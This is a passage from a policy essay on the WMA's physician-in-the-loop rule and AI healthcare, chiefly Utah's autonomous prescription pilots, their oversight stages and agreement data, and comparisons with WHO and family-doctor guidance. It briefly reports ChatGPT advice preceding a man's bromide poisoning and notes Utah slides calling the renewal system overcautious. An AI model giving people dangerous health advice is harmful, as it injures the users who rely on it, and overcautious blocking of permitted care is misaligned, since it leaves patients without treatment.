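The WMA probably didn't intend this gap. The statement's preamble makes an exception for independent tasks, which would be strange if the statement didn't cover them. Its demands for validation and equity assessments also apply to "AI systems" in general, so a company that runs a service without doctors should assume it has to meet them.

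Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain is further still from what the WMA had in mind. The developer can say that it offers information and not medical care. The WMA does require that an AI system's intended users can understand its output, and it counts patients among those users. It also suggests that medical associations consider writing educational materials for patients. Neither provision indicates how accurate a chatbot should be before the public relies on it. (The WMA's October 2026 statement on false health information is a separate policy.)

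### How the Utah pilots work

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company for a limited time, to find out whether the rules should change. Doctronic, a start-up from New York, got the first such agreement for prescriptions, and its service opened to the public around the start of 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describe how it works:

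1. The patient confirms that they live in Utah, chooses from a list of about 190 medicines and pays $4.
2. The AI verifies the existing prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works.
3. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't change a dose, start a new medicine or renew a controlled substance.
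4. The prescription goes to a pharmacist, who can also ask for a physician to look at it.

Nolla Health's system, which started on 5 October 2026, goes further by choosing treatments for new patients. Adults pay $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). They answer questions and upload photographs of their face, and the AI selects from a fixed list of acne creams and gels. It must turn away anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

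Both companies plan to reduce the physicians' role in stages:

| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions | Does a physician review each one first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 in each group of medicines | The first 100 patients | Yes |
| 2 | The next 1,000, reviewed afterwards | Up to about 500 patients, reviewed afterwards each day | No |
| 3 | A random sample, reviewed afterwards | A sample, reviewed weekly | No |

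Only the first stage satisfies the physician-in-the-loop rule. The second stage still protects patients from harms that develop slowly. If a physician notices the next day that a 90-day renewal was a mistake, the patient can stop taking the drug after a day or two instead of three months. But that stage can't prevent an immediate allergic reaction. Sampling, as in the X-ray example, can reveal that the system as a whole is getting worse but does little for individual patients.

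The stages in the table come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), but the state describes stricter rules for Nolla. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The system can advance only if physicians agree with it at least 95% of the time and it never misses a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should halt it. In the last stage, physicians must check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

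In another Utah pilot, Legion Health's AI can renew some psychiatric medicines. In October 2026 the state added August AI, for refills, and Expect Fitness, for pelvic floor exercises, but neither had begun that month. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that these pilots, along with Nolla, could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

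Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, so Nolla's system might need the FDA's permission as a medical device even with state approval. By June 2026 the FDA hadn't cleared any autonomous prescribing service, according to *The Clinician's Veto* (2026).

### Has it gone well so far?

In January 2026, physicians were approving every prescription renewal by an AI system in Utah, although Fortune (2026) wrote that month that the system was prescribing with "no doctor required". Doctronic's Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors were in the loop while "the AI is still doing all the work".

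TechTarget reported that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The company has publicly claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. If the AI had completed all the reviewed renewals, those 13 are at least 2% of them.

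Two good doctors often disagree, so a doctor's disagreement with the AI doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. A better test is whether doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and according to slides from the State of Utah, they do. The slides also describe the system as overcautious and the risk in most disagreements as mild. But a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation before deciding may just follow it, which would inflate the agreement rate. Utah could avoid this by having some doctors decide without seeing the recommendation.

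The absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety because the number of renewals is small. If a system makes *n* renewals without a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). For 600 renewals, that is one in 200. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without a serious injury.

The results also come mostly from AI working with a doctor. A group of medicines can move to the second stage only after 250 renewals in that group. There were fewer than 600 completed renewals in total, so at most two groups could have reached that stage by September. In the spring, the state office wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most outcomes later.

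Nolla's pilot has barely begun. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real cases. At that rate, fewer than 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage would get a treatment that the reviewing physician wouldn't have chosen. Acne is a sensible place to start, because the wrong cream usually means sore skin or a few wasted weeks.

Research elsewhere doesn't fill the gap. *The Clinician's Veto* identifies only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm used laboratory data to prescribe an immunosuppressant to patients with a transplant complication, and physicians could veto its decisions.

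### When people ask a chatbot themselves

Far more people use general chatbots for health advice than use the systems in Utah. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare. No regulator or doctor sees most of these questions, so nobody has a reliable count of how many people the answers helped or harmed.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the best-known experiment with members of the public in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

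The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. Participants who used the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the people without a chatbot. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right one from a chatbot's suggestions.

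The chatbots tested, including GPT-4o, are now well behind the best models, and the participants, who weren't ill, may have tried less hard than someone in pain would. A newer chatbot that asks better questions could do much better. But the experiment shows that a model's score on medical cases doesn't measure the accuracy of the advice people end up with. It also shows a limit of the physician-in-the-loop rule, since a doctor who reviews only the chatbot's answer won't find out about a symptom the patient never mentioned.

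Serious harm does occur. In 2025 doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. One case can't show how common such harm is, and search engines have also led people to bad advice. But a pharmacist selling him a medicine could have asked what it was for, and nobody had that chance with the sodium bromide.

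The Utah services are safer than a general chatbot in this respect because they ask fixed questions and can choose only from a list. These limits also mean they can help with very little. For example, someone with chest pain can ask ChatGPT about it but can't ask Nolla.

### Why let AI act alone?

The case for autonomous AI is strongest where the alternative is no care. Most counties in Utah have an official shortage of mental health providers, and the Utah Department of Commerce says this affects up to 500,000 residents. Someone who can't get an appointment before their tablets run out must either have an AI renew the prescription or go without treatment for a time. Requiring a physician protects that patient from the AI's mistakes but doesn't prevent the gap in treatment.

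Autonomous AI also saves money and time, including doctors' time. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, asked whether people would rather have their dermatologists treat basic acne or melanoma. If a physician has to approve every prescription, the patient may still pay less, but the dermatologist saves little time.

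The other main argument is that AI alone did at least as well as doctors who used it in several experiments described earlier. These results undermine the assumption that adding a doctor always helps. But the experiments mostly tested diagnosis and treatment decisions on written cases, so they don't prove that AI can safely renew a prescription.

It is also unfair to compare AI with an ideal doctor who has the whole record and plenty of time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's AI should need access to patients' health records, and uses as its comparison the information that clinicians across the United States routinely have when they renew a prescription. If a clinic's doctor renews 40 prescriptions at the end of the day from a list of names, an AI that asks each patient about side effects might be more thorough.

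Finally, Michelle Mello of Stanford says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the drugs on Doctronic's list are mostly low risk. Utah has also removed two of the riskier ones, butalbital and the heart drug flecainide.

### Why keep a physician?

A renewal can look routine to someone who doesn't know what has changed. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made this argument when they called for the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. They wrote that each refill requires a new clinical decision and patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

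Asking the patient solves only part of this problem, since people with an ulcer don't always know they have one. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, also require blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. A renewal visit is also a chance to offer a vaccine or notice a new illness, as Mello points out in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

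The state refused to suspend the pilot, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer at the time, but the later stages remove that review. The state has since involved the board more closely through a working group on AI, and listed better access to health records among its improvements to the pilot. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

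Accountability is a problem even though Utah formally provides for it. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has seen it. The company must also have malpractice cover or insure itself. An injured patient therefore has somebody to sue, unlike many chatbot users. But the named physician may never have had a chance to prevent the mistake. *The Clinician's Veto* describes this as AI acting while the clinician bears the liability, which is an extreme form of the "moral crumple zone". The WMA's phrase "human accountability" doesn't exclude this arrangement.

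Doctronic's terms also put the patient in a worse position. The paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reported that they capped damages and required individual arbitration. The state says its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and that it has asked for clearer terms.

In 2026 the American Medical Association drew "a clear line" between AI as a tool that supports healthcare and the practice of medicine, and said that AI can augment physicians "but don't call it doctor". There is good reason to discourage calling AI a doctor, because a patient who thinks a doctor has seen their photographs may not seek a second opinion. Utah could accept the AMA's line without changing anything, though, since its agreements don't license AI companies to practise medicine and a human's name is on each prescription. But Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania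 told Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, "whether or not we want to call it that".

Doctronic's later stages therefore cross the AMA's line if renewing a prescription is part of practising medicine, whatever the software is called. If it isn't, the AMA has questions about safety but no objection in principle. The AMA presumably considers renewals part of medicine, since it has warned that they "aren't routine checkboxes".

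Another worry is that a small exception will grow. Doctronic was in talks to move into Arizona and Wyoming, according to Stanford Law School. Fadul told KSL that he would like Nolla to treat patients from the age of 13, and he sees promise in using it for urinary infections and influenza. Growth isn't bad if each step has its own evidence, but good results with acne cream are almost no evidence that an AI can prescribe antibiotics safely, since a wrong prescription can leave a serious infection untreated.

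### A district with four physicians

Suppose a poor rural district has four physicians, and its nurses and clinical officers see 600 patients a day with an AI system that gives advice on each one. If a physician has to review each patient's advice and spends five minutes on it, reviewing it all would take 50 hours a day. The four physicians have about 32 working hours a day between them, even if they see no patients themselves. The district would have to do without the AI or break the WMA's rule.

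The World Medical Association wants AI to be accessible worldwide and to bridge gaps in access, treatment and outcomes ("Equitable implementation"). It also calls for AI in low-resource settings and support for tools that local people develop ("Diverse healthcare environments"). But it doesn't relax the physician-in-the-loop rule for places with few physicians.

Whether AI should act alone there depends on how many people it reaches as well as how often it is wrong. Imagine 1,000 people who need their blood pressure medicine renewed this month, in the district and in a city with plenty of doctors. Doctors make a wrong renewal 1% of the time and the AI 2% of the time:

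| | Rural district | City |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed on time by doctors | 600 | 900 |
| Wrong renewals by doctors | 6 | 9 |
| Renewed on time by AI | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong renewals by AI | 19 | 19 |
| Gaps in treatment that AI prevents | 350 | 50 |
| Extra wrong renewals with AI | 13 | 10 |
| Gaps prevented for each extra wrong renewal | 27 | 5 |

In the district, the AI does more good than harm unless a wrong renewal is, on average, more than 27 times as bad as a gap in treatment. In the city, the threshold is only five times. The same AI, with twice the doctors' error rate in both places, could therefore be worth using in the district but not in the city.

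Many people would find that conclusion uncomfortable, because the poor would get software while the rich kept their doctors. The WMA has raised the same objection to replacing physicians with less-trained staff. A government that has an app to offer may also feel less pressure to train doctors, so the district could still have four physicians in 20 years. But refusing the AI doesn't give the district any more doctors, and the 350 people without their medicine this month would go without it for the sake of a principle that mostly benefits other people.

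The error rate in the table might be too low for the district. In Utah, a pharmacist can question a renewal, a physician is available by video, and patients can get blood tests. If the district has none of these, the AI will miss more and fewer people will notice. It may also recommend a drug that the local clinic never stocks, or ask its questions in a language the patient speaks badly. For these reasons, the WMA is right to want local development, though it doesn't say who would pay for it. Adapting an existing model and testing it on local patients would probably be cheaper than building a new one.

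The district could also use its physicians more selectively. If the AI passed 28% of the 1,000 renewals to them, as in Utah's early data, they would spend about 23 hours a month on those cases at five minutes each, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. For new illnesses, the district could copy the Nairobi clinics, where a clinical officer decides and AI checks for mistakes. The evidence for this arrangement is much better than for AI that treats patients alone, and someone in the room can examine the patient, but it would still break the WMA's rule.

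### What evidence would decide it?

Agreement with doctors can't settle the question, because it doesn't measure gaps in treatment or what happens to patients later. A useful trial would randomly assign people who need renewals to usual care, AI with a physician who approves each renewal, or AI with checks on a sample of renewals. After a year, the researchers would compare blood pressure, gaps in treatment, hospital admissions and how many people had seen a doctor for any reason. Comparing the two AI groups would show what the physician's approval adds, which Utah and the WMA disagree about.

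If patients did equally well in both AI groups, the argument about missed context would be much weaker for those medicines. The WMA could still object that nobody had taken real responsibility for the decision, but it would have to explain why that matters more than the doctors' time. If more patients were injured in the group with only sample checks, researchers should find out whether a blood test or the patient's record would have prevented the injuries. If so, giving the AI access to that information might work as well as adding a physician.

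The trial would have to be large, since serious injuries from common medicines are rare. Researchers would also have to repeat it in places like the rural district, because a trial in Utah couldn't show how the AI performs where patients have no pharmacist or laboratory. For chatbots, they would need to follow people with real symptoms and record whether they sought care in time, which experiments with imaginary illnesses can't measure.

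Utah is in a good position to start, because its office has to approve each group of medicines before Doctronic can stop asking physicians to review renewals in advance. When a group qualifies, the office could drop the advance review for a randomly chosen half of patients and keep it for the rest.

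## What has followed from the statement?

The clearest documented uses of the 2025 statement are by the WMA itself. In the year after adopting the statement in Porto, the WMA cited it at the World Health Organization (WHO), took part in international talks on AI in healthcare, and adopted a related policy on false health information, but none of this shows that any hospital has changed how it uses AI.

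Citing the statement is much easier than adopting it. A health minister can quote the physician-in-the-loop rule in a speech without obliging anyone to act, but if a medical chamber writes the rule into its code of conduct, its doctors have to follow it. Even then, their work may not change, because some already review every AI output and others may ignore the rule.

### At the World Health Organization

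In February 2026, the WMA cited its AI policy when it spoke to the WHO's Executive Board for the World Health Professions Alliance (WHPA). WHPA mistakenly dates the speech to February 2025, but a WMA activity report confirms the 2026 date.

The speech is only about 120 words long, and it leaves out much of the policy it cites:

| | 2025 statement | Speech to the Executive Board |
|---|---|---|
| Final say over care | A licensed physician | "Licensed health professionals" |
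| Review of AI outputs | All of them, before they shape care | No mention |
| Bias | Assessment before clinical use, then monitoring | Assessment before deployment |
| Liability | Shared according to each party's role | Clear, harmonised standards |
| Training | AI literacy for physicians | AI literacy for the health workforce |
| Refusing AI | "Where feasible" | No mention |

Omitting the review requirement may matter more than changing "physicians" to "health professionals". If a company let AI renew prescriptions and had a pharmacist check a sample each month, it could argue that a licensed professional retains final authority because the pharmacist can stop the AI at any time. Under the WMA's rule, a physician would have to review each renewal first.

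In the WMA's defence, it was speaking for five professions and could not fit every safeguard into a speech of about a minute. But governments can now quote the WMA in support whether they want nurses to act on AI advice or want to forbid it.

The WMA gave nearly the same speech to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, on 23 May 2026. The World Health Professions Alliance's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards* (2026) describes the text as "led by WMA". This time the WMA referred to the Executive Board's report and didn't mention its own AI policy. That was a sensible choice for an audience of governments, but delegates who heard only this speech wouldn't have learned that the 2025 statement existed.

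Organisations like the WMA can speak at these meetings but can't vote, so the speeches would have an effect only if a member state took up the request. They are still good evidence of what the WMA wants from governments.

### The WMA's other work on AI

The WMA's activity report for November 2025 to March 2026 has a short section on AI. The report credits the Workgroup on Medical Technology with overseeing the work, which helps to show who wrote the statement. The same group ran the 2025 webinars, which probably explains why the statement resembles them.

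The rest of the section is about invitations and meetings:

- A researcher at Ghent University in Belgium asked the WMA to take part in a study of AI in healthcare and of how aware physicians are of gender bias in AI. The WMA passed the invitation to its members.
- The Ethiopian Medical Association wanted a keynote speaker for a conference on AI in March 2026. The workgroup recommended Jacob Mathew, one of the webinar hosts, who was to speak in a personal capacity.
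- Spain's health ministry and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, invited the WMA to a conference in Madrid in May. Its purpose was to produce an action plan for AI in healthcare. Julia Tainijoki, the WMA's senior medical adviser, commented on the draft plan at a preparatory meeting in March.

The Madrid plan was the best of these opportunities to influence policy, because Tainijoki could suggest changes before governments and experts settled the text. But the WMA doesn't report what Tainijoki proposed, so even a final plan that closely matched the statement would be weak evidence of the WMA's influence.

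The WMA doesn't always use the AI statement when it discusses technology. In November 2025, a month after Porto, it attended a meeting on technology in prisons and then sent comments for a United Nations handbook. Those comments relied mainly on its older statement on digital health. That statement may have suited the subject better, since video appointments in prison raise many of the same problems with or without AI.

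The section on AI lists no medical association, regulator or court that has adopted the statement, but some may have. The section covers only five months and mostly records the work of the WMA's own staff and officers, so it could also omit a hospital that copied the rule.

### What would count as adoption?

National codes of conduct, which made the Declaration of Helsinki binding on many doctors, are the most obvious place to look for adoption of the statement. Germany's new model code has no section on AI, but it came so soon after the statement's adoption in Porto that the omission is weak evidence of how Germany will respond.

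Rules that resemble the statement did not necessarily result from it. The Californian and Texan laws described earlier took effect before Porto, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The American Medical Association's liability policies came a year after Porto, but the association had already supplied some of the WMA's ideas.

Other organisations of doctors have reached similar conclusions. The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) announces an ethics paper in which the College accepts that AI can make care better and more efficient, but wants its use grounded in clinical integrity and professionalism. Doctors could easily have reached that position without the WMA. A medical code that required review of "all AI outputs before they shape clinical care" would be much better evidence of the statement's influence, because that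 wording is unusually strict.

Press coverage is even weaker evidence. In *Global Doctors' Group Sets Ethical Boundaries for Medical AI*, Agana (2025) called the text a "landmark statement" that establishes global principles, although the WMA cannot impose them.

To find out whether the statement changed practice, researchers would need data from hospitals. Suppose a hospital adopts the physician-in-the-loop rule, and its physicians go from reading 60% of AI-written X-ray reports before release to reading 95%. If the share rises from 60% to 85% at similar hospitals without the rule, perhaps because their insurers demanded it, the rule plausibly accounts for only about 10 of the 35 percentage points. The researchers would then have to check whether the extra reading prevented any mistakes.

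Some criticism applies to the statement without being aimed at it. For example, the *JAMA* opinion piece against keeping humans in the loop objects to the WMA's central rule, whether or not it was written with the WMA in mind. The WMA would need evidence to answer it, and the statement offers none on how often a physician's review helps.

### How does it compare with the WHO's guidance?

The WHO has published more on AI than the WMA has, and started earlier. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) lists three main publications: ethical guidance from 2021, advice on regulation from 2023, and guidance from 2025 on large multi-modal models, which are generative AI that can handle images and sound as well as text.

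The WHO's ethical guidance has six principles, which also appear in ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), a version issued by the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The first principle is to protect human autonomy. Under it, humans should remain in control of medical decisions, but they don't have to be physicians. A nurse who checked a sepsis alert and then acted on it could satisfy the WHO's principle while breaking the WMA's rule.

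The WHO also puts less weight on reviewing individual outputs. Its 2021 guidance proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help evaluate AI during development and use, and people supervise it at chosen points. A hospital could put one of those points before every diagnosis, as the WMA wants, or check a sample of results each month.

The WHO is more specific than the WMA about audits. Its guidance on large models recommends that governments require independent audits of widely used models after release, and that the auditors publish their results with separate figures for groups such as older or disabled people. The WMA also wants regular bias audits, but doesn't specify who should do them. The WHO's guidance also covers patients who use large models to investigate their own symptoms, which the WMA's statement barely addresses.

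Neither the WHO nor the WMA can force a hospital to comply. The WHO has the advantage that its members are states, which can turn its advice into law. But a doctor can understand the WMA's main rule in a few seconds and apply it to the next patient, whereas the WHO's "protect human autonomy" needs a good deal of interpretation first.

In September 2026, the WHO (2026) published a report on ethics review of health research that involves AI, with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policymakers. The report goes much further on research than the WMA's statement, whose recommendation for researchers is a single sentence.

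### What do family doctors want?

Family doctors have a particular interest in AI guidance because a tool that works well in a specialist clinic can give them mostly false alarms. They also have to judge AI advice on everything from rashes to heart failure, often without a colleague nearby who knows the subject better.

On 5 November 2026, the World Organization of Family Doctors (WONCA), whose 118 member organisations represent more than 500,000 family doctors, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in primary care. A national college of family doctors that wants an AI policy can therefore start from a text written for its own field instead of the WMA's.

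EQuiP, a European network of family doctors that works on quality and safety, has issued its own statement from a conference in Linz, Austria. It calls for technology designed "with and for primary care". This would help with the false alarms if developers tested their tools on ordinary patients in general practices. The WMA asks for practising physicians to take part in design, but a developer could meet that request by involving only hospital specialists.

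EQuiP treats safety as a shared responsibility and holds that systems should support clinicians, not burden them. The WMA agrees that systems should support clinicians but leaves final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment with the physician. This difference would affect how a mistake is reviewed. If a doctor with ten minutes per patient missed an AI error, reviewers following EQuiP's approach would first ask whether ten minutes was enough.

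EQuiP also wants patients to be able to question and refuse clinical advice. This differs from the WMA's right to refuse AI, because a patient can turn down a statin that AI recommended even if the practice can't switch off the software.

| | Who oversees AI | How specific the duties are |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | A licensed physician, for every output | Exact about who reviews and when, vague about who tests and audits |
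| WHO guidance | Humans, at several points, with governments responsible for regulation | Broad on individual decisions, more exact on audits of large models |
| EQuiP | Clinicians, who share responsibility with the wider system | Short statement of aims |

### What happened in Rotterdam?

On 10 October 2026, WMA delegates in Rotterdam adopted a statement on false health information, an effort led by the Canadian Medical Association and France's national medical council, as Drapeau-Bordage reported in *L'Association médicale mondiale s'engage contre les fausses informations sur la santé* (2026). The statement also covers chatbots.

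The World Medical Association (2026) defines false health information as any inaccurate health claim, whatever the intent behind it. This definition works well for chatbots because, if one recommends a dangerous dose, nobody has to establish whether its developer meant to mislead. The WMA says companies that run chatbots "bear significant responsibility" for limiting such claims, and should label or promote information from recognised medical sources.

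The recommendations are much less demanding. Of the statement's 27 points, nine are for physicians and only two are for companies. These companies include social media firms, search engines, online shops and online healthcare companies as well as chatbot developers. Under the two points, they should work with others on the problem "as appropriate" and strengthen their moderation of health content, for example by changing what they recommend to users and using more verified information.

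Most of this suits social media better than chatbots. A social media company can remove a false post about vaccines before it spreads widely, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so there may be no post to remove and nobody else may ever see the mistake. Using verified information should help, but the WMA sets no standard of accuracy and doesn't ask developers to test their chatbots with members of the public.

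A chatbot can also mislead someone without making a false claim, because people often leave out important details, as they did in the Oxford experiment. If someone asks about indigestion and doesn't mention the pain in their left arm, an accurate answer about indigestion could still keep them from going to hospital. A rule against false information wouldn't cover that answer, but a requirement to ask about warning signs might prevent it.

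The recommendations for physicians may do more for chatbot users. The WMA wants doctors to build enough trust that patients will discuss health information they have come across, and to take reasonable steps to correct what is false. A doctor who hears that a chatbot suggested indigestion can ask what the patient typed and then ask about the arm. Unlike the 2025 statement, these recommendations give physicians a role after someone has used a chatbot alone, but they depend on that person seeing a doctor in time.

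The WMA also says national health authorities should press social media platforms to disclose when AI has generated content and to remove medical deepfakes quickly. Authorities should consider legal action against platforms that don't comply. The WMA doesn't clearly extend these demands to chatbots. Drapeau-Bordage reports that the WMA's new president, Jung Yul Park, described realistic medical deepfakes as part of a global threat to patient safety and public trust.

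The WMA's leaders also spoke about AI more generally in Rotterdam. The outgoing president, Jacqueline Kitulu, said that AI can't replace the relationship between a patient and "a trusted health professional", or make up for health systems that fail at the first point of care (*Valedictory Speech*, 2026). Her wording is closer to the joint speeches at the WHO than to the physician-in-the-loop rule. Her warning about weak health systems is also a fair response to the hope that an app will save rural districts the cost of training doctors.

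In the inaugural speech, which the World Medical Association published, Park made six commitments. The third was to establish "clear, human-centric ethical guidelines" so that technology augments the physician's work rather than replacing it. Park didn't mention the 2025 statement, which already has that aim, or explain what the new guidelines would add. They could be a new policy, practical advice on the existing one, or part of the revision of the Declaration of Taipei.

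If Park wants a new policy, there may be time for one. The WMA adopted its first AI statement only six months after the American Medical Association's draft, so a draft in spring 2027 could reach the Assembly in Bangkok that October.
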